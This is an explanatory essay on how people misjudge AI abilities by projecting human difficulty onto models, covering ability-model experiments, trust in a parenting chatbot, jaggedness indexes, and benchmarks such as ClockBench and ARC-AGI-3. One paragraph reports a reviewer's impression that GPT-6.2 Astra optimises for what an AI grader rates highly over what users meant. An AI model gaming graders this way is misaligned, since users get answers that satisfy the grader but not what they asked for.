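A teacher will worry more about a pupil who gets 7 + 5 wrong than about one who gets a calculus problem wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux call the reasoning behind this the ability model. In this model, an agent (a person or an AI) has a single level of ability within a subject, and each task has a single level of difficulty. Success becomes more likely as ability rises and less likely as difficulty rises. As tasks get harder, success rates fall proportionally less for able agents than for weak ones. Many standardized tests use models of this kind to score students.

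Suppose able agents pass easy tasks 95% of the time and hard ones 70% of the time, while weak agents pass them 60% and 20% of the time. An observer who thinks an agent is equally likely to be able or weak sees it fail once. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is able is then

After failing an easy task: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40) = 11%

After failing a hard task: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.80) = 27%

In each line, the first number is how often able agents fail such a task, and the last number in the brackets is how often weak agents do. The same calculation for successes gives 61% after an easy task and 78% after a hard one. Failing an easy task therefore lowers the observer's opinion the most, and succeeding at a hard one raises it the most.

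This is sound reasoning about people. It can go wrong with an AI if the observer uses human difficulty in place of the AI's own. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that people perceive as

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

where λ, the degree of projection, lies between 0 and 1. If 90% of people fail a task and the AI fails it 20% of the time, someone with a λ of 0.5 treats it as a task that the AI fails 55% of the time.

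The formula follows if people start from human difficulty and adjust it using a rough impression of how hard tasks are for the AI. If *s* is the typical error in that impression and *h* is how much they expect AI difficulty to differ from human difficulty, λ is *s*²/(*s*² + *h*²). With an *s* of 20 points and an *h* of 10, λ is 0.8. People who know little about an AI should therefore project more human difficulty onto it.

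If an AI's success has nothing to do with human difficulty, which task it failed shouldn't affect our estimate of its ability. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be a strong one that gets 80% of tasks right or a weak one that gets 40% right, and that these rates are the same for tasks people find easy and tasks they find hard. After one failure, the chance that the AI is the strong one is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%, whether it failed at 7 + 5 or at calculus.

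### Predictions about ChatGPT on school mathematics

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth grade to high school level, from TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schools. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the share of adults in online tests who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of the problems right, compared with 67% for people. But it missed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly everyone could solve.

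The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen test-taker. Participants tried to solve each problem themselves before predicting, and they could earn a small bonus for accuracy. Those predicting ChatGPT's answers gave it an 80% chance of success on average, very close to its actual score, but they misjudged which problems it would solve. Their confidence fell by 0.32 percentage points for each extra point of human difficulty, from about 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest.

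Confidence in human test-takers fell about twice as steeply as confidence in ChatGPT, by 0.65 points per point of difficulty. This could mean that people only partly projected human difficulty onto ChatGPT. Or they may have projected it fully but thought machines were better at mathematics, which would also make the slope shallower because a very able agent should do well even on fairly hard problems. The tenth of participants most optimistic about human test-takers had a slope of 0.35, almost the same as the slope for ChatGPT, which supports the second explanation.

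Dreyfuss and Raux describe ChatGPT's performance as uncorrelated with human difficulty, which is a little stronger than their data can establish. They estimate that its success rate fell by 0.1 points per point of difficulty, with a standard error of about 0.1, so the data are consistent with no decline but also with a decline of 0.2. On the best estimate, people still expected success to fall more steeply with difficulty than it did, though perhaps by a smaller margin than if difficulty had no effect.

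To see how people react to a single result, the researchers had participants predict ChatGPT's answer to a hard problem, then showed them whether it had solved a different problem and let them revise their prediction. They estimated that a success on a hard problem raised confidence by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, and that a failure on a hard problem lowered it by about 5 points less than a failure on an easy one.

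Both results fit the ability model, but similarity could also explain the result for successes. The problem people had to make a prediction about was always hard, so they may have thought success on another hard problem was more relevant simply because the two were alike. If they had reasoned this way about failures, failure on a hard problem would have mattered more to them, but they reacted more strongly to failure on an easy one. The result for failures is therefore better evidence that people were judging ability, even though the effect was smaller.

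### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing adoption

If a firm's staff get 78% of its easy tasks and 23% of its hard tasks right, while an AI gets 66% of both right, the firm should keep its staff on the easy tasks and give the AI the hard ones. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, a manager who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI will never settle on this arrangement.

Suppose she starts by giving the AI only hard tasks. It gets 66% of them right, while her staff get 23%, so she concludes that it is much more capable than they are and must also be better at the easy tasks. Under a standard logistic version of the ability model, she would expect it to get 96% of the easy tasks right. She then gives it those too, and it gets 66% right.

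No single level of ability would produce 66% on both kinds of task if one kind is much harder, so the manager picks the level that best fits the two results. With equal numbers of each task, this is the level that predicts the observed average of 66%, with about 90% on the easy tasks and 42% on the hard ones. Both predictions are higher than her staff's success rates, so she keeps using the AI for everything.

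Now suppose the AI gets only 45% of each kind right. Its two scores add up to 90%, less than the staff's 101%, so the manager decides it is less able than they are. She stops using it, even though it was right about twice as often as her staff on the hard tasks. She then sees no more of its answers and has no reason to reconsider.

Dreyfuss and Raux prove a general version of this using the Berk–Nash equilibrium, a concept from economics. A decision is an equilibrium if it is the best choice given some belief, and that belief best explains the decision's results. For someone who fully projects, using AI for only one kind of task is never an equilibrium, even when it is the most profitable choice. Using AI for nothing is always an equilibrium, and using it for everything is one if the AI's overall record is good enough.

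The same mistake can first delay adoption and then lead to overuse. Suppose the AI is equally good at both kinds of task and slowly improves. The firm would gain from using it on hard tasks as soon as it passes 23%. But the manager won't use it at all until it passes about 50%, and will then use it for every task, even though her staff remain better at the easy ones until it reaches 78%.

### A named assistant and a black box

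Dreyfuss and Raux tested the theory with these same success rates, which they had chosen to make over-adoption likely. Participants assigned each of 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI and found out after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy and had a blue border, and half were hard and had a green border. Participants then decided who should solve ten more problems of each color.

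One group worked with "Morgan," an AI with a human-like logo whose sample answer appeared gradually, as if typed. The other group worked with a "black box," which the instructions described without mentioning humans. The researchers expected the black-box description to weaken projection, because people may be less likely to assume that what is hard for them is also hard for a box.

| Final decision | Morgan (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
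|---|---|---|
| AI for both kinds of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (best choice) | 55% | 73% |

The less human-like presentation cut over-adoption by more than half. It also seems to have made people judge the two kinds of problem separately. By the end, participants' beliefs about the black box's ability on hard problems did not correlate with their beliefs about its ability on easy ones, while their beliefs about Morgan were more closely linked.

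The groups are small, and the difference in over-adoption is only about 11 people. In a larger first sample of 309, the black box also reduced over-adoption, but people did not make the best choice more often. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which color was harder, so they labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the second sample. The black box also lowered people's expectations of the AI from the start, which could reduce over-adoption without changing how they reason about difficulty. When the researchers adjusted for these expectations, the reduction in over-adoption stayed about the same size.

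Some over-adoption would probably occur without any projection. Someone who tried the AI and the person on 15 easy problems each would have about a one-in-six chance of seeing the AI get more right by luck. This luck would affect both groups, so it doesn't readily explain why people over-adopted Morgan more.

The table also shows the limits of the theory. A person who fully projects never settles on partial adoption, yet over half of the people who worked with Morgan did. Most participants evidently noticed that the AI was better at one kind of problem than the other, and either abandoned the idea of a single ability or never held it.

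### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

People also project onto AI their sense of which mistakes are understandable. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on whether to install it in the front or the back is useless, but a person could have misheard the question that way. Advice on the best brand of baby food is equally useless but much stranger, and from a human adviser it would raise doubts about whether they were listening.

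Dreyfuss and Raux used real exchanges like these from Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to the closest one on a prepared list and gives that question's answer, which people have already checked. Its typical mistake is therefore to give a good answer to the wrong question. The researchers found five pairs of such mistakes in which users had asked the same thing and other parents rated both answers as equally useless. In each pair, those parents thought a reasonable human would be much more likely to make one mistake than the other.

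In the experiment, 905 current or expecting parents each read three useful answers from Dewey and then two useless ones. One group saw more understandable mistakes and the other saw stranger ones. The strange mistakes lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. When participants could choose between a link to Dewey and a link to a collection of parenting articles, 49% chose Dewey after understandable mistakes and 39% did after strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey, but that is only about 15 people and 6 people.

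According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the strange mistakes didn't indicate a worse chatbot, because Dewey picks every answer by the same matching process and most of its answers are useful. That is true of Dewey, but participants didn't know how it worked, and a chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might well be worse than average. The experiment used only one chatbot, so it can't show whether strange mistakes are a bad sign in general.

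The reaction is still an odd way to protect oneself. An irrelevant answer about baby food does little harm because any parent can recognize it. The wrong recommendations in the BCG experiment were dangerous because they were well written. If people lose the most trust after obvious mistakes, they may end up preferring systems whose mistakes they can't detect.

Trusting an AI too much may also do more harm than trusting it too little. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker who divides limited effort among projects done with an AI. A worker who overrates the AI puts too little effort into each project, and over some range this outweighs the benefit of a larger AI, so the two do worse together. A worker who underrates it puts in too much effort, which slows the gains from a better AI but doesn't reverse them. The result is theoretical, so it shows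 how overrating an AI could be worse, but not how often it is.

### One ability for every subject

The mathematics problems all belonged to one subject, while *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) examined what people expect across subjects. In January 2023, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an AI. The researchers had chosen people and AI systems with similar accuracy on each topic.

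On a test scored out of 12, participants who received no feedback expected the AI to score 3.0 points higher than they had, but another person to score only 0.8 points higher. Those who received feedback expected an AI's abilities in the four topics to be much more closely correlated than a person's, although the actual correlations were similar. They seem to have thought that people have specialties, while the AI has something closer to a general intelligence.

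Participants at first overestimated the less accurate AI systems' scores in some topics and underestimated them in mathematics and video games. After the first round of feedback, they lowered their estimates in all four topics, including the two that were already too low.

Projecting human difficulty onto AI doesn't fully explain this pattern. Participants expected the AI to have fewer strengths and weaknesses than a person, which they wouldn't have done if they had simply treated it as another person. They also relied less on their own performance when predicting the AI's than when predicting other people's. When they thought they had done badly on a set of questions, they lowered their expectations of other people considerably but hardly changed their expectations of the AI.

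That seems to conflict with the mathematics experiment, where people's confidence in ChatGPT clearly fell as problems got harder. The difference may come from the tasks. TIMSS problems range from ones everyone solves to ones 92% of people miss, and participants judged them one at a time. Kelly and colleagues' participants judged sets of 12 trivia questions, which average out much of the variation in difficulty. People may also expect a computer to know facts they have forgotten, but still doubt it can do a hard calculation.

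Biswas and colleagues found that people's beliefs about an AI also carry over between tasks that have little in common. Their scripted AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. For every 10-point difference in people's confidence at the end of one task, they measured a difference of 3 to 4 points at the start of the next. At that rate, someone who finished the picture questions 85% confident in the AI would start travel planning about 15 to 20 points more confident than someone who finished the grammar task 35% confident, even though the AI's travel plans would be equally reliable in both cases.

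Some carry-over between tasks can be reasonable, because a system that does one thing well is often better than average at others. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks are unrelated, but this is too strict, since participants knew they were dealing with the same AI. How much should carry over depends on how closely the AI's abilities are related, which users seldom know. In the experiment, any carry-over was bound to mislead because the researchers had set the accuracy of each task separately.

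### Whether experience corrects the error

All three research groups gave people feedback on the AI's answers, and each time the feedback helped but didn't remove the error. After 60 problems, a third of the people who worked with Morgan still gave it the easy problems that a person would have done better. Kelly and colleagues' participants adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets of questions, then slowly. By the end, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people, and their estimates for separate topics were still too close together.

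One reason is that people revise their beliefs too little. Biswas and colleagues asked participants how one right or wrong answer would change their confidence, to measure how firmly they held their initial belief. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to calculate how far each actual answer should have moved that belief. Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have.

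Suppose someone starts the grammar task 80% confident that the AI will get each answer right, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen it get eight of ten right. It then gets three of the next ten right. By Bayes' rule, their confidence should fall to 11/20, or 55%. Someone who adjusts only half as far ends up at 67.5%, more than twice the AI's actual accuracy of 30%. Psychologists have long found that people also adjust too little in experiments that have nothing to do with AI, so this probably isn't a special attitude toward machines. But combined with the carry-over between tasks, it can make a first impression persist well into tasks it has no bearing on.

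People learned best when the experimenters did some of the sorting for them. With Morgan and the black box, there were only two kinds of problem, each with its own color, and the AI's advantage on the hard ones was 43 points. Participants only had to track the AI's results for each color. An office worker who gives a chatbot emails, spreadsheets and contracts has to work out which distinctions matter before they can track its results. They also rarely find out whether every answer was right, and if they stop using the chatbot for a task after an early failure, they won't find out whether it has improved.

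### When projection is reasonable

Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that human projection is a bias. For someone who has never used an AI, how people would do on a task is at least a familiar guide. Judging every kind of task separately avoids false assumptions but takes much longer. By the rule of three, showing that a model's error rate is below 5% takes about 60 tasks without an error. Testing 20 kinds of task separately would therefore take about 1,200 checks, while 60 would be enough if success carried over between them.

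This shortcut improves predictions only if human and AI difficulty are closely enough related. In the mathematics experiment, people's confidence in the AI fell by 0.32 points per point of human difficulty. If their average confidence is right and we measure mistakes by squared error, their predictions are better than ones that ignore difficulty when the AI's actual success rate falls by more than 0.16 points per point of difficulty, half the drop in confidence. The best estimate for ChatGPT was about 0.1, so participants would have done better to ignore difficulty.

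People would have done better to use human difficulty when judging how AI would do on van Noord and Voors's Dutch word puzzles. Between the puzzles that all three human solvers got right and those that none did, the success rate fell by about 0.46 points per point of difficulty for GPT-4o and about 0.23 for GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning, both above 0.16.

The same puzzles show that failing an easy task can be good evidence that an AI has low ability. Suppose an answer is equally likely to come from GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning or from the much weaker Gemma 3 27B. Sol misses 4.7% of the easiest puzzles and Gemma misses 44.2%, so if the answer to one of these is wrong, the chance that it came from Sol is 10%. On the hardest puzzles, they miss 27.5% and 78.7%, so the chance after a wrong answer is 26%. These chances are almost the same as the 11% and 27% in the invented example, so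 it would have been right to judge these two models as a teacher judges pupils.

A person can be right that a model will do worse on hard tasks than on easy ones and still be far too confident about the easy ones, so projection is a poor reason to stop checking easy answers. In the mathematics experiment, 43% of all predictions about ChatGPT were exactly 100%, though it missed about a fifth of even the easiest problems. Zhou and colleagues found a partial correlation between human difficulty and model errors, but models still made errors on the easiest tasks.

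## Whether newer models are less uneven

The more a model's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's, the more people are misled when they judge what it can do by how hard tasks are for humans. This difference may change from one model to the next. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a jaggedness index to track such changes. The index puts a model's results on a common human scale and measures how widely they spread.

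For each task, let *x* be the model's score, *μ* the average human score and *σ* the standard deviation among people. The model's position relative to people is

*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

A *z* of 1 means the model does better than about 84% of people. Values above 3 count as 3 and values below −3 count as −3, so that one task on which computers are vastly better than people, such as long multiplication, doesn't swamp the rest. The index is the standard deviation of *z* across *N* tasks:

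*J* = √[(1/*N*) Σ(*z* − *z̄*)²]

where *z̄* is the average of the *z* values. *J* is 0 if the model is equally far above or below people on every task. With only two tasks, it is half the distance between the two *z* values.

The worked example compares two Google models on the AIME, a 15-problem American mathematics contest, and on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples.

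| | Mathematics contest | Visual puzzles | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 64.2% | |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (*z* = 1.99) | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (*z* = 2.29) | 75% (*z* = 0.47) | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two scores are (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99 and (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02, and half the distance between them is 1.50. Individual people are uneven too. If the two abilities were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, about 7% of people would have scores at least as far apart as Gemini 3 Pro's, and about 0.3% would have scores at least as far apart as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

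Morris and colleagues offer this example to illustrate the method, and it can't show that newer models are less uneven. The two human averages come from very different groups. Only pupils who did well in an earlier contest take the AIME, while the puzzle scores come from a broader group of adults. Most adults would solve hardly any AIME problems, so both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics if measured against them. The indexes would then be 2.01 and 1.26.

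The index in this example also had much more room to fall than to rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro already solved 13.2 of the 15 contest problems, so a later model could gain at most 0.51 standard deviations there, compared with 2.59 on the puzzles. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would have an index of 0.47. Showing a real trend would require many tasks, chosen without regard to what models are bad at, and the same human baseline for each. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

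### Olympiad mathematics and analog clocks

A better-known illustration is the contrast between models' gold-medal mathematics and their trouble with analog clocks. According to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), the medal went to Gemini Deep Think, a Google system that scored 35 points out of 42. The clock test was ClockBench, which has 180 designs of clock, and the best model got 50.6% right, compared with 90.1% for people. (R&D World gives the model's score as 50.1%.)

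These results come from different models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best clock reader in March 2026 was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 32.2%. The contrast would look starker if the results came from a single company's models. Models' errors in telling the time were also larger than people's, typically one to three hours compared with three minutes.

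The gap between models and people at reading clocks has narrowed quickly. When the technologist Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, the best model scored 13.3% and people scored 89.1%. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting read 66.7% of the clocks and people read 90.7%, according to *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026). The difference fell from 76 points to 24. With 180 clocks, the model's score has a margin of error of about 7 points, far too small to explain the improvement.

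More reasoning did not reliably help earlier models. In an older leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the ordinary version of Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% and the version that reasons before answering scored 14.4%, even though people seldom do worse when they take longer to read a clock.

Skill with clocks also did not carry over to calendars. In an early 2025 study that Stanford HAI describes, OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 80% of questions about a yearly calendar but correctly read only about 5% of the clocks. Gemini 2.0 had the highest clock score of the seven models, 22.6%, but answered only 32% of the calendar questions correctly. People think of both tasks as telling the time, and most children learn both in the first years of school.

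### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, got a nearly perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the hardest mathematics tests available. The test, from Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems that few mathematicians could solve outside their own specialty. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set of 43 problems, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds this to 98%.

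ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, scored Astra at 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that supplies a model's inputs, tools and memory during a test. On the same day, it scored Astra at 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, which controls how much of a long history remains available to the model.

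Someone who saw only the first result would conclude that Astra can do research mathematics but struggles with games that anyone can play, while the second result alone would lead them to think this weakness has gone. ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models because every company's model gets the same harness. Customers may get something closer to 99.9% if their product includes OpenAI's context management, but may not if they build their own software.

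The 37-point difference also suggests that much of Astra's trouble was with keeping track of a long game rather than working out its rules. Similarly, GPT-4 did far better with scrambled alphabets once it could run code. A track record therefore applies to a model and its software together, and changing either can make the record outdated.

Astra would still be jagged even if it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. It would be about level with people at the games but far ahead of nearly everyone at mathematics, and the index measures that gap. A model can get the same percentage on both tests and still compare very differently with people on each.

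The software matters for robots too. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes an experiment in which Astra had to use robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts with the original control software and in 10 of 10 after the researchers let it adjust movement speeds and send several commands at once. The median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The sample was small, but a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time.

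### Weaknesses in tests since October 2026

More recent tests have found new mismatches, many of them in vision. Humanity's Sixth Sense has 522 questions that people answer intuitively from images and videos, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones, or who in a room has unspoken authority. According to the Russian-language report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), people scored 93.1%, while the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%.

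Scale Labs and the startup Elorian, which created the test, examined more than 8,500 wrong answers. They attributed 94% to the model missing something in the picture and 5% to bad logic. Giving models more room to reason did not help and sometimes made them less accurate.

Heavier tool use was also a poor sign of accuracy on VIALS-AA, a set of 161 questions about scientific images. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% compared with 59%. A user who watches a model zoom in on an image repeatedly may assume it is being thorough, as a careful colleague would be. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%. The report gives no human results, so it shows that models often get these questions wrong, but not whether people would do better.

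In November, Artificial Analysis had nine models steer a simulated humanoid robot by writing code. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, compared with 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra from September. Laurente-Ticong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra played a toy piano perfectly, and that all nine models got full marks for steering around packages in a warehouse. None put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. In a separate trial, seven of the nine broke a dish at least once after being told it was fragile.

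Moravec would have expected the trouble with laundry. But the comparison with people is a little unfair, because people load washing machines with their own hands, and they would probably make mistakes too if they had to write code for a robot's three-fingered hand.

The creators of new tests look for things that current models can't do, so these results don't show that models are as uneven as ever. If developers removed nine tenths of all weaknesses, test creators would concentrate on the remaining tenth, and headline scores might be similar. The robot results are somewhat better evidence, since household chores are an obvious thing to test whether or not models are bad at them.

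### Karpathy's explanation and the car wash

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, attributes the unevenness to what training can reward. If a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming, a model can easily practice millions of times. It then improves rapidly on these and closely related tasks, while skills that are harder to score improve more slowly.

The car-wash question is an example, since a model gets plenty of rewarded practice at programming but little at noticing that the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

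A recent complaint about GPT-6.2 Astra also fits this explanation. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He adds that it seems very good at producing output that an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user meant. This is one reviewer's impression, backed by mostly negative feedback from other users. He also says people thought this problem had been solved, so a weakness that had shrunk in earlier models can apparently return.

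But a skill doesn't improve just because it is easy to check. A computer can check a clock reading as easily as a sum, and a developer can generate as many labeled clock faces as it likes, yet models were still terrible at reading clocks in 2025. Illingworth argues that these same advantages allowed the gap to close once somebody made clock reading into a benchmark. The car-wash question also has a right answer. Improvement therefore depends on which of the checkable skills developers choose to reward.

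The explanation also doesn't predict which model will have which weakness. Companies train their models in broadly similar ways, but the models differ greatly on the two most famous failures. The table combines Li and colleagues' results on questions of the car-wash type with the ClockBench scores in the AI Index.

| Model | Car-wash type of question | Analog clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 8.9% |
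| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 50.6% |

GPT-5.4 was the worst of the three models on the car wash question and the best on clocks. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two tests may have used different reasoning settings. But Claude answered the car wash question correctly and did badly on clocks, so its correct answer was not a sign that it had stopped making simple mistakes.

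The same happens on a smaller scale among skills that computers can check. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits Epoch AI's index of model capabilities by subject. Astra scores a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

### Whether the gaps will last

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, expects AI to remain uneven. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025), she argues that some work will stay hard to check, and that much of it depends on context models lack, such as what colleagues agreed in a hallway. Better training on problems with known answers does little to solve either problem.

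In *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick argues that AI's remaining weaknesses act as bottlenecks, because a system that is superb at most of a job still can't finish it if it fails at one necessary step. When developers fix that weakness, progress can look like a sudden leap.

*On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) uses a simple model to show how large the leap can be. If every step of a job has to succeed, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose a job has three steps, and an AI succeeds at two of them 99% of the time and at the third 50% of the time, while a person succeeds at each step 90% of the time.

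AI alone: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.50 = 49%

Person alone: 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 73%

AI for two steps, person for the third: 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90 = 88%

If a new model raises the AI's success rate at the weak step to 95%, the AI finishes the job alone 93% of the time, nearly twice as often as before, even though its average success rate per step rises only from 83% to 98%. Until then, dividing the work gives the best result, but somebody has to know which step is weak. Coey adds that some jobs are too messy to divide this way.

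Others think general progress fills the gaps. Coey disputes the common argument that AI will stay uneven because evolution gave people skills that machines lack. He says AI has steadily caught up on skills that evolution presumably favored, such as recognizing faces, producing language and judging what others think, and he sees no reason why scientific taste and judgment should be different. The extrapolation is reasonable for skills that involve text and images, but the robots' trouble with laundry suggests that manual skills may take longer.

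The best evidence for general progress may be a test of whether models can spot mistakes in furniture assembly. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*, reports that Epoch AI assembled three pieces of IKEA furniture with deliberate mistakes, took 60 photographs, and asked models to find the faulty step using the manual. Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model in November 2025, scored 28%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 80% ten months later. Unlike clocks, badly assembled furniture was not a well-known AI failure, so developers are less likely to have trained models specifically on it. Difficulty for the models had no clear relation to IKEA's complexity rating for each piece. It depended more on how well hidden the mistake was and on the angle of the photograph.

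Morris and colleagues think jaggedness will probably last. They acknowledge that it may be temporary, because a sufficiently advanced AI might teach itself whatever it was still bad at.

Part of this dispute is over what counts as less uneven. Coey observed in May 2026 that AI's best performance keeps rising while its worst remains well below human level, so the gap between them is growing. But he points out that by the time an AI's worst skill matches people's, its other skills will be far better than theirs.

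Suppose a model is 3 standard deviations above people on one task and 1 below on another, and its successor is 6 above and 1 above. Without a limit on extreme values, the jaggedness index rises from 2 to 2.5. With the limit of 3 that Morris and colleagues use, it falls from 2 to 1. A user who only cares whether the model does either task worse than a typical person would say the problem has gone. The gaps that people complain about could therefore disappear even if Toner is right that AI will stay jagged.

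### What a repaired failure can prove

After a failure becomes famous, a developer can train its next model on similar questions. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell whether this happened or the model improved more generally.

Suppose a developer has either trained a model on hundreds of car-wash questions, which leaves its success rate on other questions with an unstated condition at 20%, or improved its common sense, which raises that rate to 95%. The model now answers the car-wash question correctly in either case, so that answer doesn't show which the developer did. But if the two explanations were equally likely at first, one right answer to an unpublished question with a different unstated condition raises the probability of a general improvement to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.20), or 83%.

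Claude Opus 4.6 shows why such checks are needed. It scored perfectly on Li and colleagues' scenarios with an unstated condition, but often went wrong once they removed the condition. Training on similar puzzles or general caution could have caused this.

Training a model on a task it does badly can improve its performance on only some versions of that task. In a study that Stanford HAI describes, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 5,000 synthetic pictures of clocks. The models improved on familiar styles but not on real photographs, distorted dials or clocks with thinner hands, whereas a child who has learned to read one clock can usually read others.

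Uneven training data may be part of the reason models needed fixing. Popular Science's *Why does AI suck at making clocks?* points out that sellers set most watches to 10:10 in product photographs because it looks attractive. A model could therefore train on a huge number of watch photographs but few that show a quarter to four.

ClockBench keeps most of its clocks private, as The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* explains, so developers can't train on the answers. But they can train on millions of other clocks. GPT-5.6 Sol's 66.7% is therefore good evidence that it can read new clocks of these designs, but much weaker evidence that it can read other instruments. The Decoder also mentions an earlier study in which GPT-4o scored 54.8% on dashboard tasks that included clocks and gauges. ClockBench lists the same model at 5%, so a model's scores can differ widely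 even between two tests that involve reading dials.

Testing models on other instruments would help show how far the improvement on ClockBench extends. synthsentience's *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* attributes the trouble partly to pointers that stop short of the labels. Models read a hand almost perfectly when its tip reached the numbers, but often failed when they had to extend its line outward, as with a short hour hand. The post predicts the same mistakes with speedometers, compasses and pressure gauges. If GPT-5.6 Sol has learned to extend a line, it should read all of these better than models did in 2025. If it has only learned clocks, an engineer who trusts it with a pressure gauge because it can tell the time is still misjudging which tasks are alike.

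## Predicting a model's failures from measured features of tasks

Measurements of a task and a model might tell an engineer whether the model will read a pressure gauge correctly, which she can't tell from its skill with clocks. Gans's model of tasks on a line shows how valuable that knowledge would be. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) try to predict failures by rating questions on 18 scales and learning from a model's past results which ratings go with failure. Their predictions were well above chance even on unfamiliar tests, but missed many errors.

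### Why a good average can hide large gaps

Gans assumes that the right answer drifts randomly along his line of tasks, following Brownian motion. Neighboring tasks therefore have similar answers, and a known answer reveals less about tasks farther away. He also assumes that the points where the AI has the correct answer fall at random, with the same average density everywhere. The AI makes the best possible estimate from those points, so all its errors come from missing knowledge.

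Users don't see where the known points are, and even the average spacing is easy to misread. Suppose the average gap between known points is 10. Random placement gives the gaps an exponential distribution, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. A task that lands at random on the line is on average 10 away from the next known point on its right and 10 away from the one on its left, so it falls in a gap with an average length of 20. The general formula for this average is

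average of (gap length)² / average gap length = 200 / 10 = 20

Only 5% of the gaps are longer than 30, but 20% of tasks fall in them. The average squared error in a gap is one sixth of its length. Assuming a typical gap of 10 would therefore give an expected squared error of 1.7, but the average over tasks is 3.3.

Gans treats scaling, which means training larger models on more data, as adding more known points. Doubling their density halves the average error and doesn't make the expected error larger on any task. But the gaps keep the same relative sizes. The average gap is now 5, the average task falls in a gap of 10, and 20% of tasks still fall in gaps more than three times the average length. Gans concludes that scaling makes a model more reliable without making it less jagged. (He means that its errors stay as unevenly spread, whereas the jaggedness index compares models with people.)

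This conclusion depends on the new points also landing at random. If a developer spaced the original points evenly, every gap would be 10 and the average error would fall from 3.3 to 1.7, the same drop as from doubling the number of points. Gans argues that as models improve, filling the worst gaps becomes more worthwhile than adding points at random. Developers work on known weaknesses, so real models may become more even than his basic version predicts.

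### What a map of the gaps would be worth

Gans sets the value of a perfect answer at 1 and the value of not using the AI at 0. Any other answer is worth

1 − squared error / *q*

where *q* is the largest error at which the answer is still worth using. High stakes mean a small *q*. If the average gap is 10, a user who can't see the gaps should use the AI only if *q* is at least 3.3.

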